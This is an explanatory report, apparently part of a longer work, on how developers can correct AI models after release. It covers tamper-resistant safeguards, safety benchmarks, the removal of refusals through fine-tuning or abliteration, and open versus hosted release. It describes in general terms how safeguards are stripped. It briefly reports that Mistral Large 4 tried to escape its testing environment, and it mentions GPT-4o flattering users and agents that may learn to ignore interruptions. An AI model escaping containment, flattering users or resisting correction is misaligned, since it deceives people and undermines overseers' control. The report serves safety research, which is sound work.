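Many customers may lose little if prompting now works as well as OpenAI says. But in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters says that prompts and retrieved documents cannot keep a personality consistent. A participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asks whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned model will have been wasted. These customers can keep their training data, but they can't take the trained weights to another provider.

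The loss to safety research could be more serious. Qi et al., Betley et al., and Dubiński et al. all fine-tuned OpenAI's models and found faults that OpenAI's ordinary tests had not revealed. Outside researchers can still fine-tune open-weight models, but they can't assume that the results apply to OpenAI's newest systems. OpenAI could reduce this loss by letting vetted researchers fine-tune current models under close monitoring. There would be far fewer of these researchers than there were fine-tuning customers, and the models they fine-tuned would never need to be available to the public.

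Customers who still want fine-tuning have several alternatives. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google offered it for Gemini models through Vertex AI and Amazon offered it for Claude models through Bedrock. Microsoft (2026) published later retirement dates than OpenAI's for several of the same models, although it did so in February, before OpenAI announced the closure.

| Service | Models customers can fine-tune | Who holds the variant | How long it lasts |
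|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, existing customers only | OpenAI | Until 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Microsoft | GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, GPT-4.1 for a year after training ends (February 2026 plan) |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models | Google | Google decides |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude models | Amazon | Amazon decides |
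| Crusoe | A selection of open-weight models | The customer, if it downloads the weights | As long as the customer likes |

Crusoe, a cloud company, started its fine-tuning service in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a process much like OpenAI's, in which the customer chooses a model, uploads data and leaves the training to the provider. But Crusoe returns the finished weights in a standard format, so the customer can run them anywhere. That is attractive to customers whose variants OpenAI will switch off in January.

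It also means some customers OpenAI turns away may end up with downloaded variants that neither Crusoe nor the original developer can correct. Nobody has published figures on how many customers are moving this way, so it is unclear whether closing the service will increase or reduce the number of fine-tuned models that can be corrected.

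## Safeguards built to survive tampering

A provider that runs the training itself can refuse a customer's data or block the finished model. But anyone who holds the weights, whether the developer published them or a thief copied them, can retrain the model on anything and delete any classifier or monitor that came with it. That leaves only the safeguards inside the weights. Researchers have tried to increase these safeguards' tamper resistance, the degree to which they survive deliberate changes to the weights.

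Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The developer can only hope to make harmful retraining so laborious that few people manage it. Resistance to tampering is also useful only up to a point, because an attacker who can afford a large share of the original training cost could train a new model with no safeguards.

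### Measuring resistance

Tamper resistance is the number of training steps, or the amount of data or computing, needed to restore the blocked behaviour. In one step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts the weights once. A handful of steps can undo ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe a test for tamper resistance in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They fix the attacker's budget, for instance at 500 steps, attack the model in many ways, and score its safety after each attack. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks.

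The test also has to measure general ability, because a model whose weights had been replaced with random numbers would resist tampering but be useless. Attacks can damage ability too. If retraining makes a model answer questions about weapons but ruins its knowledge of chemistry, the answers are of little use to the attacker. A full result therefore includes the attacker's resources, the safety score after the attack, the ability lost when the developer installed the safeguard, and the ability lost in the attack.

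### Training against simulated tampering

In the method that Tamirisa and colleagues propose, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly attacks its own model during training:

1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. It need not resist tampering yet.
2. The training software copies the model and retrains the copy on dangerous text for up to 64 steps.
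3. It measures how much of the blocked knowledge or behaviour the copy has recovered.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving general ability. It then goes back to step 2 with another attack.

For dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 of these rounds. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

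Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over the attacks the developer trains against. L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on the dangerous text D_TR. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still predicts the harmless text D_retain well and processes it much as it did after step 1. The two λs set the balance between resistance and ability.

An attacker retrains the model to reduce its prediction error on dangerous text, so the researchers tried choosing L_TR to make that error as large as possible. The error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly. They had better results with a loss that is lowest when the attacked model assigns equal probability to every possible next token. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made almost no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

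Researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with up to 26 attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The test questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | Best older method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
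|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge inaccessible where older methods had failed, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points. It did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model with its usual refusal training.

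The post-attack figures are averages, but a real attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against some kinds of attack not included in its training. When the researchers added one of these to the training, the model's accuracy in biology after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can therefore defend against an attack they know about, but they have to identify it before an attacker uses it.

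Outside testers then found that TAR's protection at 1,000 steps depended on how the attacker shuffled the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug that had limited their own tests to data orders already used to train the model. Once the bug was fixed, the protection held for about 500 steps and varied after that.

TAR is also expensive, because it simulates fresh attacks for every adjustment. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector" δ, and reuses δ for several adjustments in a row. Each adjustment reduces

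α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error on safe answers and α is a number between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the model safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before one.

How well PATCHER worked on a model with 1.5 billion weights depended heavily on the attacker's data. After retraining on one harmful dataset, the model complied with 18.2% of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. After retraining on another, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit was gone. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in both cases, but the developers of a competing method ran these tests.

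### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and PATCHER are meant to stop an attacker from recovering what the model has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data to try to prevent the model from learning about it at all.

The filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then determines which of the other documents to remove, and the whole process uses less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The stricter version removes every document that contains two or more of the terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, and many were harmless.

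The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this retraining, withstanding more than ten times as much tampering as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

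Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Filtering therefore also protects against customers who weaken a safeguard by accident.

Each of these 10,000-step attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors, which is less than $140 if such a processor rents for $4 an hour. The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable data would be harder to get. WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material an attacker would have to collect and find experts to judge. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attack would need, so the number of steps is a poor guide to its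 cost.

Filtering has a clear weakness, because the filtered models still made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model, since they could read the passage themselves. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

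The team also tried teaching the models false biology by mixing altered versions of the dangerous papers into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the altered papers often increased the filtered models' scores on the test.

It isn't clear how far the main result extends, because the models were small, had no training as assistants and answered mostly multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and that developers publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons. Filtering may also suit some dangers better than others, since much of the knowledge a model needs to attack a computer system is also needed to defend one.

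Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A model can be rude or compliant without knowing any special facts, and it may even need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it.

### Removing knowledge, or making harmful retraining backfire

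If a large model's training data contained something dangerous, few developers will want to retrain the model from scratch. They can instead try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The usual methods change the model's answers but leave much of the knowledge in the weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning make it accessible again.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that it helps to follow unlearning with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". After unlearning, the teacher's outputs no longer display the unwanted knowledge, so a student that starts from random weights learns the rest without it. The researchers' method, UNDO, instead starts the student from a copy of the teacher's weights with noise added. This should take less compute than training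 a new model, but the evidence comes from models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps, according to the summary in *Deep Ignorance*.

Another approach allows harmful retraining but makes it ruin the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains how one such method, SEAM, works. A task's gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error on that task fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM calculates one gradient for harmful answers and one for ordinary tasks, then trains the model until the two point in opposing directions. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

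TAR and SEAM both leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, and Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known methods can often reach it without any retraining. They propose an additional defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after one of those methods. It follows the same pattern as TAR, with each round of training simulating abliteration on the model and measuring how well the altered version produces harmful text. The training software then adjusts the original model to make the altered version worse at producing such text, and trains the original to keep refusing.

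On a small Gemma model from Google, ART reduced that attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, TAR and ART together reduced it from 99% to 67%, and reduced the success rate of harmful retraining from 76.6% to 43%. ART alone made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding ART to a Gemma model that already had TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%. An attack that works two times in three is still a serious threat, and Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers will have to eliminate the harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

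### TamperBench

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their own defences against, and their results tend to look better than those of outside testers. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites that gap as a reason for building a common test.

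They applied it to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. They tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two retrained the model on harmless data, as an ordinary customer might. Six retrained it on harmful data, in some cases in other languages or together with jailbreak techniques. The ninth interfered with the model's internal activity while it was running, without changing its weights.

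An attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers therefore tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage. They measured damage with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They counted a setting only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, one Qwen model reached its highest harmfulness score while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, and such a model might give little practical help to a criminal.

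For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst attack gave scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Even harmless retraining raised the scores. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, each to the same three models. The table gives the average harmfulness after deliberate tampering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defence averaged 0.85.

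| Defence | Harmfulness after deliberate tampering | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no improvement on the other two models | In the version its developers published, a fall from about 0.45 to 0.18 |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on two models | Little or no loss in the published version of CRL, a loss of 0.14 with Booster on one model |
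| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more on the Llama models | A fall from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |

TAR is slightly ahead on resistance to tampering, but a developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost more than half its score for such a small gain. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models barely usable and still easy to misuse.

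The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. With well-chosen settings, Booster reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it reduced a Llama model's score only to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences whose settings Li and colleagues tuned brought any model's score below 0.82. They also found that a defence's success depends on the model's design and how much safety training it has already had, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to its own.

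TamperBench tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, not filtered models, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance*. That figure still comes from the method's developers. For now, leaving knowledge out of a model looks like the most promising way to limit what a tampered copy can do, and nothing yet makes refusals durable.

### Nobody tests whether the model still accepts correction

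A safeguard against answering weapons questions limits the harm a copy of a model can do, but it doesn't make the copy correctable. To be correctable, a tampered copy would at least have to keep accepting correction, for example by stopping when its overseer tells it to and admitting its mistakes.

TAR, PATCHER, ART, *Deep Ignorance* and TamperBench all measure refusals, dangerous knowledge or general ability. None of them measures whether a model still accepts correction after tampering, so their results don't show whether a tampered model would obey an instruction to stop.

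Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give an agent a long task, tell it to stop halfway, and record how often it stops. They could also ask it to undo a step or to report anything it did without permission. They would then retrain one copy of the agent on harmless data and another on data that rewards finishing the task no matter what, and repeat the test on both. The harmless case may matter more in practice, because a company that fine-tunes an agent to complete more orders could unknowingly teach it to ignore interruptions.

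A developer could in principle use TAR to protect a model's tendency to accept correction, by replacing L_TR with a measure of how often the attacked model fails to stop when told to. But the results so far suggest that this would be difficult, because accepting correction is a tendency, like refusing, and TAR protected refusals much less well than it blocked knowledge. Filtering is even less likely to help, since a developer can't make a model accept correction by removing facts.

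Harms's warning about misuse applies here too, because whoever runs a stolen or published copy of a model gives the instructions. If training makes obedience to overseers permanent, a thief gets a permanently obedient model. The developer could train the model to accept major changes only with a secret code, but the person running the copy could try to train that condition away.

### When repair looks like tampering

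Tamper resistance may hinder changes that the developer or an honest user wants, because nothing in a training step identifies who ordered it. For example, resistance that stops a criminal from teaching a model dangerous virology may also stop a vaccine laboratory from correcting the model's mistakes about viruses.

Repairing a protected model by fine-tuning it on unrelated subjects seems to leave its safeguards in place. Tamirisa and colleagues took a TAR model protected against dangerous biology and fine-tuned it on economics texts. Its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the dangerous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. PATCHER's developers also report that their models remain useful after ordinary fine-tuning.

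These safeguards may also harm honest users whose data is close to the protected subject. When TAR resists an attack, the attacked model also does badly on general questions. Its developers don't consider this a problem when the user is an attacker, but they warn that honest users must keep protected material out of their data or they may end up with a poor model. That may be hard for the vaccine laboratory, because its papers overlap heavily with the protected subject. SEAM is designed to cause this kind of damage, so a few papers that fall within the protected subject could harm the laboratory's model in every other subject as well.

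The developer can correct a faulty safeguard more easily than its users can, provided it has kept the version of the model from before the resistance training. Tamirisa and colleagues needed their earlier version when they discovered that the data meant to preserve harmless knowledge contained a good deal of dangerous text. They cleaned the data and trained new TAR models with the same method, which a user who has only the published weights can't do. Correcting a filter that removed too much is harder, because the developer may have to train the model again with the missing documents.

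The developer of a filtered model can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the provider of a hosted model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The model's ability to use passages it has never seen is a weakness when the weights are public, but here it would let the provider grant and revoke access without changing the weights.

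A TAR model resists tampering because certain kinds of training make little progress from its starting weights. This differs from the resistance to correction that worries alignment researchers, in which a model notices that it is being retrained and decides to resist. But the practical result can be similar if the developer protects the wrong thing. If OpenAI had made GPT-4o's personality resistant to retraining in April 2025, before anyone had noticed the flattery, the company could still have gone back to the previous version, but training the flattery out of the new one would have been much harder.

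This is a reason to protect only narrow prohibitions that the developer is very unlikely to regret, such as a ban on help with making nerve agents. The model's personality, judgement and general aims should stay easy to change, because faults tend to appear there after release. Unfortunately, the disposition to accept correction should stay easy to change too, because protecting it would also protect any mistake in the version the model learned.

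### Copies the developer cannot update

Even if a safeguard survives every attack, the developer can't update a downloaded copy of the model, change its system prompt or switch it off. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o for everyone, but it could not take back gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A tamper-proof safeguard against weapons advice would not have helped if gpt-oss-120b had also turned out to flatter its users.

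Tamper resistance is part of the preparation in the correction loop. It reduces the damage from copies the developer will never reach. If the weights are stolen, it may also give the developer some time to warn people before criminals have a fully unlocked model. The developer has to install it before the weights leave its control, when it knows least about how people will attack them.

The same applies to faults in the safeguard itself. Tamirisa and colleagues could train TAR against an attack they had missed, but if they had already published the earlier model, an attacker could keep using it.

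## What is lost when weights are released openly

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of correcting the model after release. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework and described its restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for such models.

Most of the controls pass to whoever runs a copy. A hospital that downloads a model can log its staff's conversations with it, try a new version on one ward first, and keep the old files in case the new ones are worse. If the hospital repairs a fault, every other copy still has it. A criminal with the same files has no reason to use any of these controls.

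### What happens to each control

Releasing weights openly first weakens monitoring. The developer no longer sees users' requests, so it has to learn about faults from researchers, the press and whatever users choose to report.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't return to a more restricted stage of release, as with GPT-2. It also can't maintain separate access tiers, because everyone gets everything the weights contain. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, so publishing one would publish the other.

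The developer can still restore an older version on its download page or take the page down, but copies already downloaded keep working. The developer also loses control over fine-tuning. The safeguards inside the weights remain, but Hossain and colleagues could defeat the refusals of all 21 open models they tested.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can check every request | Companies that serve the model can check their own users' requests | None, and the developer may not know the copy exists |
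| Staged release | The developer can pause or go back a step | Works only until publication | The thief skips the remaining steps |
| Tiered access | The developer sets safeguards for each account | Everyone has the full model | The thief has the full model and decides who else gets it |
| Rollback and withdrawal | Reaches every copy on servers that the developer or its partners control | The developer can offer a repair, but existing copies keep working | No effect on the stolen copy |
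| Fine-tuning limits | The developer can refuse customers, data and variants | Licence terms only | None |
| Tamper resistance | Matters mainly if customers can fine-tune | Refusals are easy to remove, missing knowledge is harder to restore | The same, if the developer built it in before the theft |

### How many models have lost their safeguards

Removing safeguards has become routine. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their trained refusals deliberately removed. It also counts 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 per original, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers.

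Removing refusals used to take some knowledge of how a model works inside. In abliteration, for instance, a person finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. In late 2025, a free program called Heretic reduced this to a single command. New original uploads of models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month before its release to about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the new uploads, so other methods, or unlabelled uses of Heretic, must have grown too.

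*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A third count, which 10a Labs summarises, found 8,608 and reported that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. These totals can't be added together because they overlap and use different definitions. 10a Labs also used GPT-5 to classify the models, without human review. Still, there is little doubt about the scale, since three groups each found thousands.

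The harm these models do is harder to measure. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend them. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The rest were ambiguous, and many were general chatbots. The projects averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so most probably have few users. The count doesn't include private tools, which a careful criminal would prefer.

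### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't correct a model after release needs to know beforehand how dangerous a modified copy could become. It can't learn this by testing the version it plans to publish, because that version refuses harmful requests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff therefore fine-tuned the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

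In one study of an open-weight model, researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general benchmarks.

They then trained the model for harmful use in biology and cybersecurity. In the biology training, it used a web browser to answer specialist questions and to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. The cybersecurity training used 264 hacking exercises from public competitions.

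The altered gpt-oss was compared mainly with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

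The hacking practice made little difference. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. The altered model often failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too early.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

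The comparison with other open models is fairly convincing. The team did not fine-tune those models for harm, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could be and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

The estimate of the worst case is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology text OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Released weights also stay available to attackers indefinitely, so someone could use a training method invented in 2027 that a 2025 test could not have included.

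Few developers publish results from tampering tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found such results only for gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned staged deployment or methods for tracing copies. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI gave particular weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that a fair assessment should cover not only whether an open model can help someone do harm, but also what that person could do with a search engine or a hosted model, which defences already exist, and how easily people could strengthen them. The marginal risk is the extra harm that remains.

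An open model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals already write good ones and spam filters stop most of them. It may add a lot if it mainly lets thousands of new people attempt fraud, and in that case the risk assessment needs evidence about those new people.

Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, because keeping gpt-oss private would not have removed DeepSeek's models from anyone's computer. But the result depends on which models the release is compared with. An open model that answers dangerous requests adds more risk when hosted models reliably refuse them, so improving the safeguards on hosted models can increase the marginal risk of an open one.

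Small increases in risk from successive open releases can also add up to a large one. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A fixed limit on the score would do that, but someone has to set it before open models reach it.

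### A hosted preview: Mistral Large 4

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, which lets it observe real use while it can still withhold them. The French company Mistral took this approach with Large 4, a model of about a trillion weights that it promotes for cybersecurity. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and said it would release the weights soon.

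Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that security experts and government authorities were to test a less restricted version of Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, before a release planned for 27 October. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral planned to release the weights once security tests were complete. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral published them on 29 October, which was 23 days after the preview began.

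The preview was a real stage in the release, but it had two weaknesses as a safety check. Mistral had promised the weights by the end of the month, which put pressure on anyone who might have wanted more time. Mistral also kept training the model during the preview. According to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the published version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview, so the public had been trying out different weights from the ones it can now keep permanently.

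Even with an unchanged model, the preview would have needed a lot of use to reveal rare faults. If it had handled 100,000 conversations a day, it would have had a 95% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in about 770,000 conversations. Rarer faults would probably have remained in the released weights.

Large 4 also tried to go beyond its testing environment. According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. Mistral can contain the model on its own machines, but anyone who downloads it and runs it as an agent has to build their own containment.

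Casper and colleagues describe another intermediate stage, in which users run some of a model's layers themselves and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Users can't run the model without the developer, so the developer can still stop the service. But the two sides have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Researchers also don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

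### Repairs and removals after publication

Once the weights are out, the developer can publish a repaired version and ask people to switch. A bank will probably switch if the repair stops the model from inventing account balances, but someone who uses the model to write malware won't switch to a version that refuses. The repair also won't reach everyone who uses fine-tuned or compressed copies until people fine-tune or compress the new version.

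Hosting sites can remove harmful variants, but copies elsewhere remain. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says copies of those models remain elsewhere and concludes that removing an original does little to reduce its availability. It bases this conclusion on the number and spread of copies, and gives no download figures from before and after a removal.

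The same data suggests that removal might do more if it focused on a few large distributors. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, and 43% of the GitHub projects mention Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. The number of new projects rose as such services matured, months before Heretic increased the supply of models. If these few distributors refused stripped models, casual users would have more trouble finding them, though determined users could still compress a model themselves.

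Sites would also have to identify the models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% of the stripped models as violating its content policy. A developer can try to make its models easier to recognise by putting a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in the weights. But Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable.

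A licence gives the developer some power over companies that obey it. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that anyone may fine-tune the model and use it commercially, but a company offering it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral could use those licences to require monitoring and quick repairs. That would cover people who use the model through a licensed company, but criminals who run it themselves would ignore the terms.

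Companies that serve an open model can monitor it much as its developer would. They see the requests and can add classifiers, block accounts and replace the weights for all their customers. Mistral does some of this on its own service and warns that these safeguards do not automatically carry over to copies that customers run themselves.

Some companies use a lack of safeguards as a selling point. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a smaller Mistral model with its safeguards stripped out, which refuses only 2.2% of the time, according to 10a Labs. Others then produced 73 repackaged copies of it. A company like this is technically able to correct the model for its customers, but it has a commercial reason not to restore the refusals.

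### The case for openness

Open weights let researchers look inside a model, retrain it and publish results that others can repeat, and no company can end their access if the results are embarrassing. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, which let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The experiments on tamper resistance also depended on open models. As OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, outside researchers will need open models even more.

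Open weights can also protect privacy. A law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its clients' documents to anyone, whereas Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But the largest models need expensive hardware. According to news.at, all the examples in Large 4's documentation use eight graphics processors, so a small firm might have to rent them from a cloud company and trust that company with the documents.

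No single party can switch off an open model or be forced to do so. By contrast, customers can suddenly lose access to a hosted model, as the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Stock told reporters that it would be "impossible to contain access" to Large 4 once it was out. CNA notes that open release protects users from being cut off but also lets anyone use the model.

Users of open weights can also set their own rules. Mistral says Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. The scores don't show which model is more skilled, but the refusals matter to defenders who can't get into a restricted tier. Both defenders and attackers can use Large 4 without anyone's approval.

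The strength of the case depends on who suffers from the model's faults. If an open model flatters its users or miscalculates invoices, the people running it have a reason to fix their own copy, and they may do so sooner than a distant developer would. If it helps someone make a biological weapon, the person who could correct that copy is the one misusing it. Casper and colleagues think some models might enable serious misuse even if published with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power.

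### How long hosted-only control lasts

Keeping a dangerous model on the developer's servers limits who has its abilities only until someone openly releases an equally capable one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Hossain and colleagues put the gap at several months.

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. If open models still trail closed models by the estimated 6 to 12 months, including in hacking, they should reach a similar level between October 2026 and April 2027. Large 4 came out early in that period, but its Cybench result doesn't show whether it matches Mythos.

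The gap is longer for someone with an ordinary computer. About 41% of the stripped models in 10a Labs' data have 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card, while Large 4 has about a trillion. This difference in size protects people from casual misuse more than from organised crime. If a suitable processor rents for $4 an hour, a gang could rent the eight needed to run Large 4 for $32 an hour.

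A six-month delay before open models catch up is useful if defenders finish protective work in that time. Otherwise, people face the same danger six months later. If approved users find a flaw in a browser and its maker fixes it during the delay, the fix still protects people afterward. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than six months and the next threat may need a different vaccine.

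### Theft

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can do everything that an open release allows. Before an open release, a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and test how harmful a modified copy might be. The developer of a hosted model may instead rely on classifiers and account checks, which a thief can omit when running the model. A stolen copy of a leading hosted model may therefore be more dangerous than any model a developer would choose to publish.

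Fewer people are likely to have a stolen model than an openly released one, at least at first. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep its copy secret, and the developer might not learn of the theft for months. The public would get none of the benefits of openness. The thief could also search for jailbreaks on the stolen copy, where the developer could not detect the failed attempts, and then use the successful ones against the hosted service.

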